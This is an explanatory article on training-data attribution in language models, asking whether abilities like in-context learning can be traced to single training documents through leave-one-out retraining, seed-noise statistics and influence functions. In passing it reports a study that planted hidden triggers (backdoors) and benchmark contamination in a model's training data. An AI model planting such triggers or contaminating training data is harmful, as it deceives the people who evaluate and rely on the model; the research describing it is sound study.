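# Can Emergent Abilities of Language Models Be Attributed to Individual Training Documents?

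## What it would mean to attribute an ability to a document

Training-data attribution assigns each part of a model's training data a score for its contribution to something the model does. It grew out of statistics, where researchers wanted to know which unusual data point had skewed a regression line, and it now extends to language models with more than a billion training documents. Some of what these models do has an obvious source. If a model recites a poem, for example, the poem was probably in the data. But a model can also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability it could not have copied from any document. Researchers disagree over whether anyone can credit such an ability to particular documents, or whether it comes from many documents acting together in a way that scores for single documents cannot capture.

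### Pretraining, few-shot learning and induction heads

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Most of its training is pretraining, in which the network predicts each token in a corpus of documents, such as web pages, books and computer code, from the tokens before it. The loss measures how badly it predicted. After each batch of text, the training program calculates the gradient, which is how much a tiny change to each of the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, would raise or lower the loss. The program then changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained a family of models this way on 143,000 batches of about 2.1 million tokens each. A thousand-word document contributes only a very small part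 of one such update, and the finished weights contain no record of how it changed them.

A capable pretrained model given the text "sea: mer, bread: pain, milk:" continues with "lait". The words "French" and "translation" aren't in the prompt, and the model's weights don't change. Doing a new task from examples in the prompt is called few-shot learning, or in-context learning. It is the standard example of an emergent ability, which is an ability that smaller or earlier models lack and that appears, often abruptly, with more scale or training.

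The term "in-context learning" refers to two different measurements. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) distinguish few-shot performance on a specific task from a model's general tendency to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured that tendency as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th. This difference correlates with few-shot performance on average, but it does not isolate any particular skill, so a document that improves it may not have helped with a skill such as translation.

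The same work describes a mechanism that may explain much of this. An attention head is a component that, at each position in a text, fetches information from earlier positions. Suppose the text runs A B ... A, where A and B are any two tokens. A head in an early layer copies the identity of each token into the position after it, so the position of B now carries the information that A preceded it. When the model reaches the second A, a head in a later layer, called the induction head, uses this information to find the position of B and raises the probability that B comes next. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". It does the same with strings of random tokens, so it cannot be a stored table of common word pairs.

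Olsson and colleagues suspect that looser versions of this circuit, which match similar tokens as well as identical ones, account for most in-context learning. Their evidence is causal for small models and largely correlational for large ones. The circuit is hard to attribute to particular documents because so many could have contributed to it. Training on any text that repeats a phrase, such as a contract, a song with a chorus or a long XML file, pushes the network slightly towards forming the circuit, even if the text doesn't describe the circuit or any task.

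### Outputs, facts and abilities

An attribution score can measure a document's influence on a single output, a fact or a general ability, and much confusion comes from not specifying which. A single output might be the answer "3,475 kilometers" to a question about the diameter of the moon. A fact is something a model ought to produce under several phrasings. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), for instance, tested facts with three templates per relation, such as "X was born in Y" and "The birthplace of X is Y". A general ability shows only as an average over many prompts, such as the share of 200 unseen arithmetic problems that a model solves.

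Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, call the effect of one training example on one test example pointwise influence, and note that most methods calculate influence on a whole test set by summing the pointwise values. If the test set is meant to test an ability, a document that helps on half the prompts and hurts on the other half scores about zero, the same as a document that has no effect. The sum also depends on what the test set measures, and a benchmark covers only one aspect of an ability.

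The unit of training data that should receive credit is also unsettled. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists studies that assign credit to single tokens, individual samples, groups of samples, and whole domains such as a dataset or a type of website. The individual sample is the usual choice by convention, but that choice is disputed for abilities like few-shot learning.

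### Removing, reweighting and replacing

"This document contributed" is normally a counterfactual claim, meaning that the model would behave differently if its developers had trained it without the document. The simplest version is the leave-one-out effect. Let θ be the weights after ordinary training, θ₋z the weights after training without document z, and L(q; θ) the loss on a test text q. The leave-one-out effect of z on q is L(q; θ₋z) − L(q; θ). A positive effect means the model predicts q worse without z, so z helped. Removing a set of documents and retraining gives the group effect of that set. Both are cases of counterfactual retraining, in which a researcher trains a second model on altered data to see what the alteration changes.

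Loss is convenient to use, but it can change even when the meaning of the answer doesn't. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) propose comparing what the two models assert. On the moon question, a source would count as contributing if a model trained without it answered "At least 3,000 kilometers", which no longer supports the original figure. It would not count if the model answered "3,475,000 meters", which is the original length in different units.

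Researchers can also do more to a document than remove it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three interventions. Let f be any measure of the model's behaviour.

- Removing document z: the question is the size of f(θ₋z) − f(θ), averaged over the randomness of training.
- Reweighting it: give z the weight 1 + ε in place of 1, and the question is the rate at which f changes with ε, at ε = 0.
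- Replacing one data mixture w with another, w′: the question is the size of f(θ_w′) − f(θ_w).

An answer to one of these does not carry over to the others. Slightly reweighting a document shows how fast the model changes near the current dataset, which predicts the effect of removing the document only if the response is close to linear over the whole change in weight. Influence functions, which use gradients and curvature to estimate how slightly reweighting an example would change a model, rely on this assumption whenever someone uses them to predict a removal. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) represents removal by setting the extra weight to −1/N in a dataset of N examples.

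Replacing text is a different intervention from deleting it. Biderman and colleagues retrained the last 7% and the last 21% of a Pythia run after changing most masculine pronouns in the text to feminine ones, and the models scored lower on a test of gender bias. This shows the effect of the swap but not the effect of deleting the same documents, which would also have removed everything else in them.

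Even an experiment that only removes documents involves a choice about what, if anything, replaces them. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models on equal parts web text and arithmetic. When they removed some of the web text, the model solved 15 more test problems than after a random removal, but the share of arithmetic in the remaining data had risen from 50% to 57%. The larger share of arithmetic may explain the gain, even if the removed web text did no harm.

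### Causes and supporting text

Worledge and colleagues also name two kinds of attribution that everyday talk of "sources" conflates. Contributive attribution identifies training data that caused a behaviour, in the counterfactual sense above, while corroborative attribution identifies text that supports an output. The strictest corroborative test checks whether the output appears word for word in the source. Exact-match tracing applies this test to a training corpus.

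A document can corroborate a model's answer without having helped the model produce it. An astronomy page that gives the moon's diameter corroborates that figure in any model's answer, whether or not the model trained on the page. If thousands of other pages give the figure, deleting this one probably changes nothing. A page that never mentions the moon may still have helped the model answer questions in kilometres. Corroboration hardly applies to a general ability such as few-shot learning, because an ability is not a claim that a text could support. An article explaining induction heads supports statements about them, but there is no reason to expect that training on it helps a model form them more than training on any other article of similar length and repetitiveness.

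### Why the data must be open

Contributive claims require knowing what the model was trained on, and most leading developers do not publish that. For example, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) searched a public corpus as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data, so it is unknown whether the models were trained on the documents it retrieved.

Open-corpus models remove that obstacle. Pythia consists of 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights), all trained on public data in the same order. Biderman and colleagues released 154 checkpoints of each model (copies of the weights saved during training) and a tool that reconstructs the exact contents of every batch. A researcher can restart training from a checkpoint with one thing changed.

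OLMo, now usually written Olmo, is a more recent series from the research institute Ai2. The base models in *Olmo 3* (2025) have 7 and 32 billion parameters, and their corpus holds about 1.26 billion documents. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (August 2026) describes how two researchers scored a sample of 5.68 million of these documents to trace the model's social reasoning. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026) announced five smaller models with 1,707 checkpoints, released partly because Pythia has aged. Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, so researchers can't use it to trace the abilities that MMLU tests.

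Retraining an open model still takes a lot of compute. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, retrained Pythia models of up to 160 million parameters, but for Olmo models of 1 and 7 billion they could only inspect the highest-scoring text. So the strongest evidence in this field tends to come from models much smaller than the ones whose abilities people most want explained.

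### Four ways a document's score can fail

The estimate may be wrong. Retraining a large model once for every document would take too much compute, so researchers use approximations, which can miss a real effect. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that influence functions often match leave-one-out retraining poorly in neural networks, though they approximate a different quantity well. A better formula could in principle correct the estimate.

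A document's effect on an ability may be real but too small to distinguish from the random variation between training runs. Two runs on identical data differ if their random starting weights differ, and *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that when an ability appears depends on those weights. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the number of retrainings needed grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many models for each document.

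A document's effect may depend on which other documents are present. Suppose either of two documents is enough to teach a skill. Removing one changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, yet removing both destroys the skill. If the skill instead requires both documents, removing either one destroys it, and the separate effects add up to twice the group effect. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) treats both patterns, redundant and complementary data, as natural features of training. Even perfectly measured leave-one-out effects would mislead anyone who assumed additivity, meaning that a group's effect equals the sum of its members' effects. Sindlinger and colleagues restricted their test of influence functions to properties that plausibly depend on specific examples, because their design cannot isolate a property that emerges from interactions.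 This restriction is sensible, but it excludes the abilities at issue here.

Lastly, there may be no unique way to divide credit. Suppose a skill requires three documents together, and someone has retrained the model with every subset of them, without noise. Deng and colleagues describe two standard rules, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value. Both average what a document adds to subsets of the others, but they weight the subsets differently. Shapley gives each document a third of the credit, and Banzhaf gives each a quarter. Both rules use the same retraining results, so no further experiment could determine which number is right.

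### Three positions

Some researchers hold that abilities are collective products of the data. Chen and colleagues deleted or duplicated the training samples that scored highest for forming induction heads. This changed how fast the heads formed, but the models ended up with heads of similar strength, and they call the final formation a "collective property" of the training distribution. On this view, a document can make an ability develop sooner without being its source.

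Others blame the estimators and expect better ones to recover document effects. Some of the best support for this comes from Lee and colleagues, who checked their scores with the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between the predicted effects of removing subsets of the training data and the effects measured by retraining. It was only 0.17 to 0.22 over a full run of an 86-million-parameter model, but 0.86 to 0.99 over stretches of 100 steps in a 152-million-parameter model. However, the rankings of individual blocks of text correlated at no more than 0.09 across random seeds, so the better estimator recovered effects specific to one run.

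Patterns at the level of data families, such as worked examples or bare arithmetic facts, did survive. The remaining position, that kinds or properties of data are the right unit, rests on results like this. *DebugLM* (2026), which trains a model to name the data source behind an answer, tags whole sources because finer tracking is "fundamentally misaligned with how language models learn". Matlin and colleagues give the fullest statement of the view. They argue that a ranking of documents is useful only for the run that produced it, whereas researchers can test a property on other corpora and other models. They say they would be refuted if selection rules derived from attribution failed to beat rules that need less compute, on new corpora and with total compute held equal. This test would settle whether attribution is worth the compute as a way of choosing data, but properties could fail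 it and still be the right unit for explaining where an ability came from.

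## The effect of one document, measured by retraining

An attribution score predicts how a model would differ if it had been trained without a particular document. Researchers can test this prediction by retraining the model without the document and comparing the two models, so they treat the difference, called the leave-one-out effect, as the standard for judging scores. But two models trained on identical data also differ, often by much more than one document could account for, so it's unclear whether anyone can measure the leave-one-out effect.

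### Why two runs on the same data differ

A training run starts from random weights and reads the data in a random order. Researchers control both with seeds, numbers that fix the output of a random number generator. Hardware also adds variation, because a graphics processor may add the parts of a long sum in a different order each time, and rounding at each step makes the totals differ very slightly.

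*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the first two sources, starting weights and data order, in language models with 300 million parameters. Across five runs, the final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. If the two effects were independent and additive, varying both would give a standard deviation of about 0.0105. Instead, either one alone produced nearly all of the variation, which suggests that training amplifies any small difference to about the same final size.

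Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained an image classifier twice with everything fixed, except that they changed one weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent. After three passes through the data, the two models' accuracies differed by more than 10 percentage points. Both ended near 90% accuracy, but when Summers and Dinneen repeated the experiment many times, changing a different weight each time, the final models varied about as much as models trained with different seeds.

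Researchers disagree about how much the hardware contributes to differences between training runs. In Summers and Dinneen's classifier, variation in low-level GPU operations had nearly the same effect as changing all the starting weights. *The FID Lottery* (2026), which retrained an image generator 24 times with every seed fixed, attributes the spread between its runs to the seeds and not to numerical noise. Researchers can often make the hardware behave deterministically, though this slows training somewhat.

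Scores on ability tests also vary with the random seed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models with three seeds, and their average benchmark score ranged from 54.0 to 54.5. The measured effect of an extra training stage on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so whether the stage seemed to help or hurt depended on the seed. van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added 45 runs to the Pythia models and found highly consistent training dynamics apart from a few outliers. Pretraining is therefore fairly stable by the usual standards, but half a point is a very large amount of noise when measuring the effect of one document.

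### How many runs it takes

Suppose a researcher trains n models with a document and n without it. Let s be the standard deviation between runs on the same data. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the document's true average effect, d, with a standard error of s√(2/n).

The usual convention is to accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and to ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For that, d has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the false-alarm limit plus 0.84 for the power). Solving for n gives:

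n ≈ 2 × 2.8² × (s/d)² ≈ 16(s/d)²

Detecting an effect as large as s takes 16 runs per arm, while detecting one of s/100 takes 160,000 per arm, or 320,000 in all. In the 300-million-parameter models above, s/100 is a change in loss of about 0.00008. In a corpus of a billion documents, a typical document may well change the loss by less than that.

Pairing the runs by seed can reduce the number of runs needed. The researcher trains both models from the same starting weights, on the same batches in the same order, with the document as the only difference. Subtracting one result from the other then cancels any effect of the seed that the two models share. If ρ is the correlation between the paired results, the researcher needs about 16(1 − ρ)(s/d)² pairs.

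| True effect | Unpaired runs per arm | Pairs if ρ = 0.9 | Pairs if ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s/10 | 1,600 | 160 | 16 |
| s/100 | 160,000 | 16,000 | 1,600 |
| s/1,000 | 16,000,000 | 1,600,000 | 160,000 |

However, removing a document is itself a small change, and training may amplify it like any other. Summers and Dinneen's one-bit result implies that ρ was close to zero for their classifier, in which case pairing would have saved almost nothing.

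Pairing should work better when the change comes late. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks identically except for a small change to the weights at a chosen point in training. Changing a single weight reliably made the two networks diverge only if the change came early. Networks that started from pretrained weights were orders of magnitude more stable. Summers and Dinneen saw sensitivity to small changes decline much more slowly, with nearly full variation even when they held everything fixed for the first 50 of 500 passes. A researcher therefore can't assume that a given network becomes stable early.

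### Experiments that removed one example at a time

*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) showed that noise can easily hide these effects. The study used image classifiers small enough to test every pairing of a training image with a test image. One dataset had 150 training and 900 test images of handwritten digits, and the other had 500 training and 500 test photographs. For each training image, the study compared ten runs that included it with ten that left it out, taking five late checkpoints from each run, and tested whether the effect of removing the image differed from zero.

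When the starting weights varied, the p-values averaged 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for the photographs. An average of 0.5 or more is no better than chance. Fixing the starting weights and varying only the batches lowered the average to 0.025 for the digits, but it was still 0.487 for the photographs. Results were worse for larger models. On the digits, the average rose from 0.025 with a two-layer network to 0.786 with a vision transformer. A few pairs of images showed clear effects in most of the experiments, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for pairs like these.

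In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on a language model, with more seeds and tighter control. They trained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on 1,024 sequences of Wikipedia text from the WikiText dataset. Before computing any scores, they picked 50 of the sequences at random. Then, for each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one of the chosen sequences, for a total of 2,550 runs. Within a seed, all 51 models shared the same starting weights and batches, except that the missing sequence left one batch with seven sequences instead of eight. They also made the GPU operations deterministic.

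The LoRIF study measured how each of 50 removals from the training data changed the loss on 487 validation texts, and averaged the changes over 50 seeds. This follows the "distributional" view that a document's effect is a property of many possible training runs. For each text, the study ranked the removals by measured effect and compared that ranking with the scores from two influence-function methods. The rank correlation averaged 0.397 (95% interval 0.385–0.408) for LoRIF, the study's own method, and 0.365 (0.353–0.377) for LoGRA, the method it builds on.

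This is decent evidence that the effects of single sequences are real and that averaging over seeds recovers some of them. Pure noise would have produced correlations around zero. The intervals are too narrow for this purpose, because they come from resampling the validation texts and not the 50 removed sequences. But even if all 487 texts had behaved like a single text, a chance correlation over 50 removals would have a standard error of only about 0.14.

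The experiment can't settle how good the scores are. Li and colleagues report neither the sizes of the effects nor how well the effects measured on one half of the seeds match those measured on the other half, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 0.4 and 1 comes from bad scores and how much from noise left in the measurements. For example, if half of the variance in the measured effects were noise, even a perfect method would reach a correlation of only about 0.71. Each sequence also made up about 0.1% of the training data, a share about a million times larger than that of the average document in Olmo 3's corpus.

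A document's effect on how well the model predicts that same document should be the easiest effect to find, but even this is hard to detect. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, pretrained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on random halves of a dataset. They tried to tell from a model's loss on a text whether the text had been in its half. They measured success as the chance that a text from the training data ranks above one from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. With 128 comparison models and ordinary single-pass training, the figure stayed below 0.7. If the losses are roughly normally distributed, 0.7 corresponds to an effect of about three quarters of s, which would take about 30 runs per arm to detect.

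Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, found much the same in a real training recipe. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the training of OLMo 2 1B, an earlier model in the Olmo series, and swapped in one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. They compared the result with Ai2's original run, which used the same seed. Across the 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents used for single exposures, training on a document raised its log-likelihood by an average of 0.0221 nats per token (nats are the units of the loss). The effect is clear when averaged over thousands of documents, but at a 1% false-alarm rate the main statistic detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents individually, and a refined one detected 8.8%. A document's effect on a general ability is presumably smaller still, because researchers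 test abilities with entirely different text.

### Choosing what to compare

Open-corpus models let researchers choose where the second run starts and what happens to the document in it.

Retraining from scratch matches the definition of the leave-one-out effect exactly, but it takes a lot of compute. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) needed 15 days on a machine with eight H100 GPUs to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens. At that rate, the 320,000 runs in the calculation above would take the machine about 13,000 years. People who retrain from scratch therefore tend to remove groups of examples. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) removed 20, 50 or 100 examples at a time, and did so for only four test texts.

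Continuing from a checkpoint takes far less compute than retraining from scratch. Banaei and colleagues repeated 50 billion tokens of training and skipped the 4 trillion that came before. If Kwok and colleagues are right, the paired runs should also stay closer together. But this only measures the effect of training on a document late. If an ability formed before the checkpoint, as induction heads probably did, we can't find out which documents formed it by removing documents from the later training.

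Using small proxy models is another way to reduce the compute needed, but it is risky for studying emergent abilities. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained models of four sizes on data that included synthetic maths problems. Only the models with at least 546 million parameters learned to reason through the problems. A researcher who used only their 179-million-parameter model would have concluded that the problems had no effect on reasoning.

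There are several ways to take the document out:

- **Deletion** drops the text. If the researcher deletes a lot of it and keeps the number of passes the same, the model also takes fewer training steps. Li and colleagues point this out about a second experiment, in which they deleted up to a quarter of the data: the change from the full-data model partly reflects less training.
- **Masking** leaves the document in its batch but multiplies its loss by zero, so it contributes no gradient. Nguyen and colleagues did this. Every other example keeps its place, and the number of steps stays the same.
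- **Replacement** puts other text in the document's position, which keeps the amount of text constant. The result is the document's effect minus the effect of whatever replaced it.
- **Matched random removal** is a control to run alongside any of these. The researcher removes other documents of the same kind and length, to see whether the chosen ones matter more than their neighbours would.

The matching has to cover the kind of document as well as the amount of text, which it didn't in Lee and colleagues' web-text removals. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, arXiv papers that were never inserted still gained 0.0421 nats per token, apparently because the model had been trained on other arXiv papers. Inserted papers gained only 0.0232 more than their matched partners. Without the partners, a researcher would have credited each inserted paper with both amounts, even though the larger one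 apparently came from other papers.

### Ten experiments in one run

Bordt and Pawelczyk reduced the compute needed per experiment by running ten experiments in a single retraining of OLMo-2-1B from scratch. One experiment added texts about fictional people and things, another added the maths problems, and others contaminated the data with benchmark questions or planted hidden triggers. Together, the experiments modified 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the data. The new model had the same starting weights as the original and, apart from the modifications, the same batches, so the original could be the comparison for all ten experiments.

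The two models were very similar overall. The validation loss was 2.6100 with the experiments and 2.6088 without, and accuracy on held-out benchmark questions was 55.15% and 55.51%, respectively. Individual experiments still had visible effects. The maths problems replaced only 0.09% of the data but clearly improved the model's accuracy on such problems, including some that needed more steps than any in training. Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies, and all five gave the same qualitative results.

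One experiment could change the outcome of another. To test this, Bordt and Pawelczyk took a checkpoint of the original model and trained it briefly with about 1% of the data replaced by material from one experiment, then measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeated this for each experiment to build a table whose off-diagonal entries show how the experiments affect one another, and added a row for training on material from all of them at once. To check that the method can detect interactions, they first applied it to standard benchmarks. Training on the answers to one science exam, ARC-Easy, raised the score on a harder one, ARC-Challenge, by 6.2 percentage points. They found no significant interactions among their own experiments, though the test doesn't suit one of them, in which the model completed passages it had never seen word for word.

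The design works well when the experiments target unrelated behaviours and each has a large effect. It would be much less useful for dividing up the sources of a single ability. Bordt and Pawelczyk warn that experiments aimed at similar behaviours may interact, and this applies to documents that contribute to the same ability. The test covers experiments only one at a time and all together, so it could miss an interaction that appears only in some smaller combination or only after long training. Each model size also had a single modified run, so an effect close to the size of the seed noise would be hard to recognise.

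### Why unlearning is an imperfect substitute

Machine unlearning modifies a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. If it worked perfectly, it would give the leave-one-out effect without retraining. But a document also affects what the model learns from later training data. Unlearning starts from weights shaped by all of this later training, so it has to estimate how training would have gone without the document, and the only way to check that estimate is to retrain.

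Nguyen and colleagues also measured the effect of giving a trained classifier one more training step on an image, which is roughly unlearning in reverse. The average effects of that extra step didn't correlate with those of leaving the image out from the start, which gives some reason to doubt that local changes to a finished model can substitute for retraining. Unlearning is also noisy, because both the original training and the unlearning are random. For this reason, *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) used 75 separately trained image classifiers and ran unlearning on each with ten different seeds.

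Saved checkpoints allow other measurements without retraining, but these measure different things. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, estimated how far each example's gradient moved Pythia models towards their final weights. This describes how an example contributed to the path a training run took, but doesn't show where the run would have ended without it.

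### No effect, or an effect too small to see

If a researcher fixes the seed and makes the hardware deterministic, a single retraining gives the exact effect of removing a document from that run. But if training amplifies every small change, removing almost any document would have changed the model by a similar amount. The exact effect then mostly reflects chance details of that run, which makes it less useful than it may seem for explaining where the model's ability came from. This may partly explain why Lee and colleagues' block rankings failed to transfer between seeds. The average effect over seeds is more informative, but estimating it takes many runs.

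A document may have had an effect even when such an experiment finds no significant difference. With n unpaired runs per arm, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 4s/√n, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. With 16 runs per arm, it will usually miss effects much smaller than s. More runs would eventually reveal a small effect, or bring the estimate closer to zero if the document's average effect is zero.

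At the scale of a real corpus, no practical experiment on a single document can distinguish a very small effect from an effect of exactly zero, but the difference can matter greatly for groups of documents. Suppose 10,000 documents each improve an ability by s/100. If their effects add up, removing all of them would lower the ability by 100 times s, which one pair of runs would be enough to detect. If each document instead had an effect of exactly zero, removing all of them would change nothing, unless they were substitutes for one another.

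## Influence functions and why they mispredict retraining

Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s, are the best-known way to estimate a document's effect on a model without retraining it. They work well for the simple models those statisticians used, but in neural networks their predictions often disagree with the results of retraining. Researchers have argued for years over whether the formula or the tests are at fault. If the formula is at fault, a low influence score is poor evidence that a document contributed nothing to an ability.

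### The derivation

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the technique into modern machine learning. Start with the average loss over N training examples,

R(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ; θ),

and suppose that training found the weights θ̂ that minimise it. Now give one example, z, a small extra weight ε. The new best weights, θ̂(ε), minimise R(θ) + ε L(z; θ). The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

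∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(z; θ̂(ε)) = 0.

This holds for every small ε, so we can differentiate it with respect to ε. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. At ε = 0 the result is

H · dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z; θ̂) = 0,

which rearranges to

dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ̂).

This is how fast the weights move as z gains weight. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a test text q shows how fast that loss changes:

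dL(q; θ̂)/dε = −∇L(q; θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ̂).

Each example has a weight of 1/N to begin with, so removing z means setting ε to −1/N. The predicted leave-one-out effect is therefore

(1/N) ∇L(q; θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ̂).

A positive value predicts that the model would do worse on q without z. If we ignore H, the value is large when a small step that improves the model on z also improves it on q. The inverse Hessian adjusts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training examples. If moving the weights in one direction barely raises the loss on the rest of the data, H is small in that direction and its inverse is large, so a single example can move the weights far that way.

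A researcher can save a lot of compute by multiplying the gradient for q by H⁻¹ first, then taking the dot product of the result with each training example's gradient. Scoring a whole corpus for one test text then takes one calculation with the Hessian, plus one gradient per document.

### A model with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight θ and always predicts θ. Its loss on a data point x is ½(x − θ)², and its training data are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so θ̂ = 4. The second derivative of the average loss, H, is 1.

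The gradient of the loss on the 10 is θ̂ − x = 4 − 10 = −6, so dθ̂/dε = 6. Removing the 10 means setting ε = −1/5, so the predicted change in the weight is 6 × (−1/5) = −1.2, from 4 to 2.8. Retraining on the other four numbers gives their mean, 2.5, so the predicted change is a little too small.

The prediction for a test loss is much worse. For a test point at 3, the loss at θ = 4 is 0.5 and its gradient is 1, so the formula predicts a change of 1 × (−1.2) = −1.2. That would bring the loss to −0.7, which is impossible for a squared error. The actual loss after removal is 0.125. The formula extends the slope at θ = 4 in a straight line, but the true loss curve flattens out and rises again once θ falls below 3.

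These errors shrink quickly as the dataset grows. With 1,000 data points and the same mean, removing one data point with value 10 changes the test loss by −0.005988, and the formula predicts −0.006.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum. Developers usually stop training a large network earlier, to save compute or avoid overfitting, so the gradient isn't zero and the equation we differentiated doesn't hold. A large network can also have many minima, and which one it approaches depends on its starting weights. The formula describes how the current minimum shifts, but a model retrained from new starting weights may end up near a different one.

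The Hessian must also be invertible, with positive curvature in every direction. In large networks, most of its eigenvalues (the curvatures along its main directions) are close to zero, and dividing by them gives very large, unstable numbers. Others are negative, and along those directions the formula predicts movement with the wrong sign. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, report that the most negative eigenvalue of their image classifier was about −5. Researchers usually compensate by adding a small positive constant to the curvature, but the regularisation in that network's training was only about 0.0001, far too small to offset −5.

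Finally, the change in weight has to be small enough that the response is approximately linear. Removing one document among a billion changes the weight by only 0.000000001, but removing a large group of documents is not a small change. Even when the change is small, the model's final parameters must respond smoothly to it, and in some networks training amplifies even a one-bit difference.

The Hessian is also impractical to invert. It has one entry for every pair of weights, so for a model with a billion weights it has 10¹⁸ entries, which is too many to store.

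### Damping and EK-FAC

Damping deals with flat and negative directions by adding a constant λ to every eigenvalue, which replaces H with H + λI. With the gradient of −6 from the example above and λ = 0.01, damping reduces the predicted rate from 6 to 5.94 where the curvature is 1, and from 6,000 to about 545 where it is 0.001. The reduction is therefore mainly in the flat directions. Damping also changes what the formula estimates. Bae and colleagues point out that it has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the trained weights, which ordinary retraining doesn't include.

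Researchers often replace the Hessian with an approximation called the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its weights near their current values. It has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses, so any positive λ makes it invertible.

To make this matrix small enough to use, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* relied on an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It works in several steps:

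1. Treat the layers of the network as independent, so that each layer has its own, smaller matrix.
2. Approximate each layer's matrix as a product of two much smaller ones. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full matrix has 10¹² entries. The two factors have two million entries between them.
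3. Use the factors to find the main directions of curvature, but measure the curvature along each direction from data. This is the "eigenvalue correction", and it relaxes the assumption in step 2 that inputs and gradients are independent.
4. Add λ to each measured curvature and divide by the result.

Older methods approximate the product with the inverse Hessian iteratively, which can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. In the study's tests, EK-FAC was similarly accurate and orders of magnitude faster.

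### The argument over fragility

Koh and Liang's tests of influence functions were encouraging. They trained logistic regression, which has a single minimum, on images of handwritten digits. For the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on a misclassified test image, the predictions closely matched the effects of retraining. They also tested a convolutional network that hadn't converged and whose Hessian had negative eigenvalues. With damping, the predicted and actual effects of the 100 most influential images had a correlation of 0.86.

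That network had only 2,616 weights, though. To keep the compute manageable, Koh and Liang removed each image and continued training from the finished weights for 30,000 steps instead of retraining from scratch. Starting from those weights makes the network more likely to stay near the original minimum.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested a wider range of networks and were much more pessimistic. They first used the Iris dataset of 150 flowers to train a network small enough that they could compute its Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights that tends to make the loss more bowl-shaped) and 0.51 without it. Widening the single hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

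Results on images varied with the network and the test image. With weight decay, the correlation for the highest-loss digit image was 0.95 in a small convolutional network but 0.24 in ResNet-50, a much deeper one. In the small network, the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. The correlation was high only for the most influential training images and fell sharply for those with middling scores. This is a problem for attributing abilities, because nearly all documents in a corpus probably have middling or low scores.

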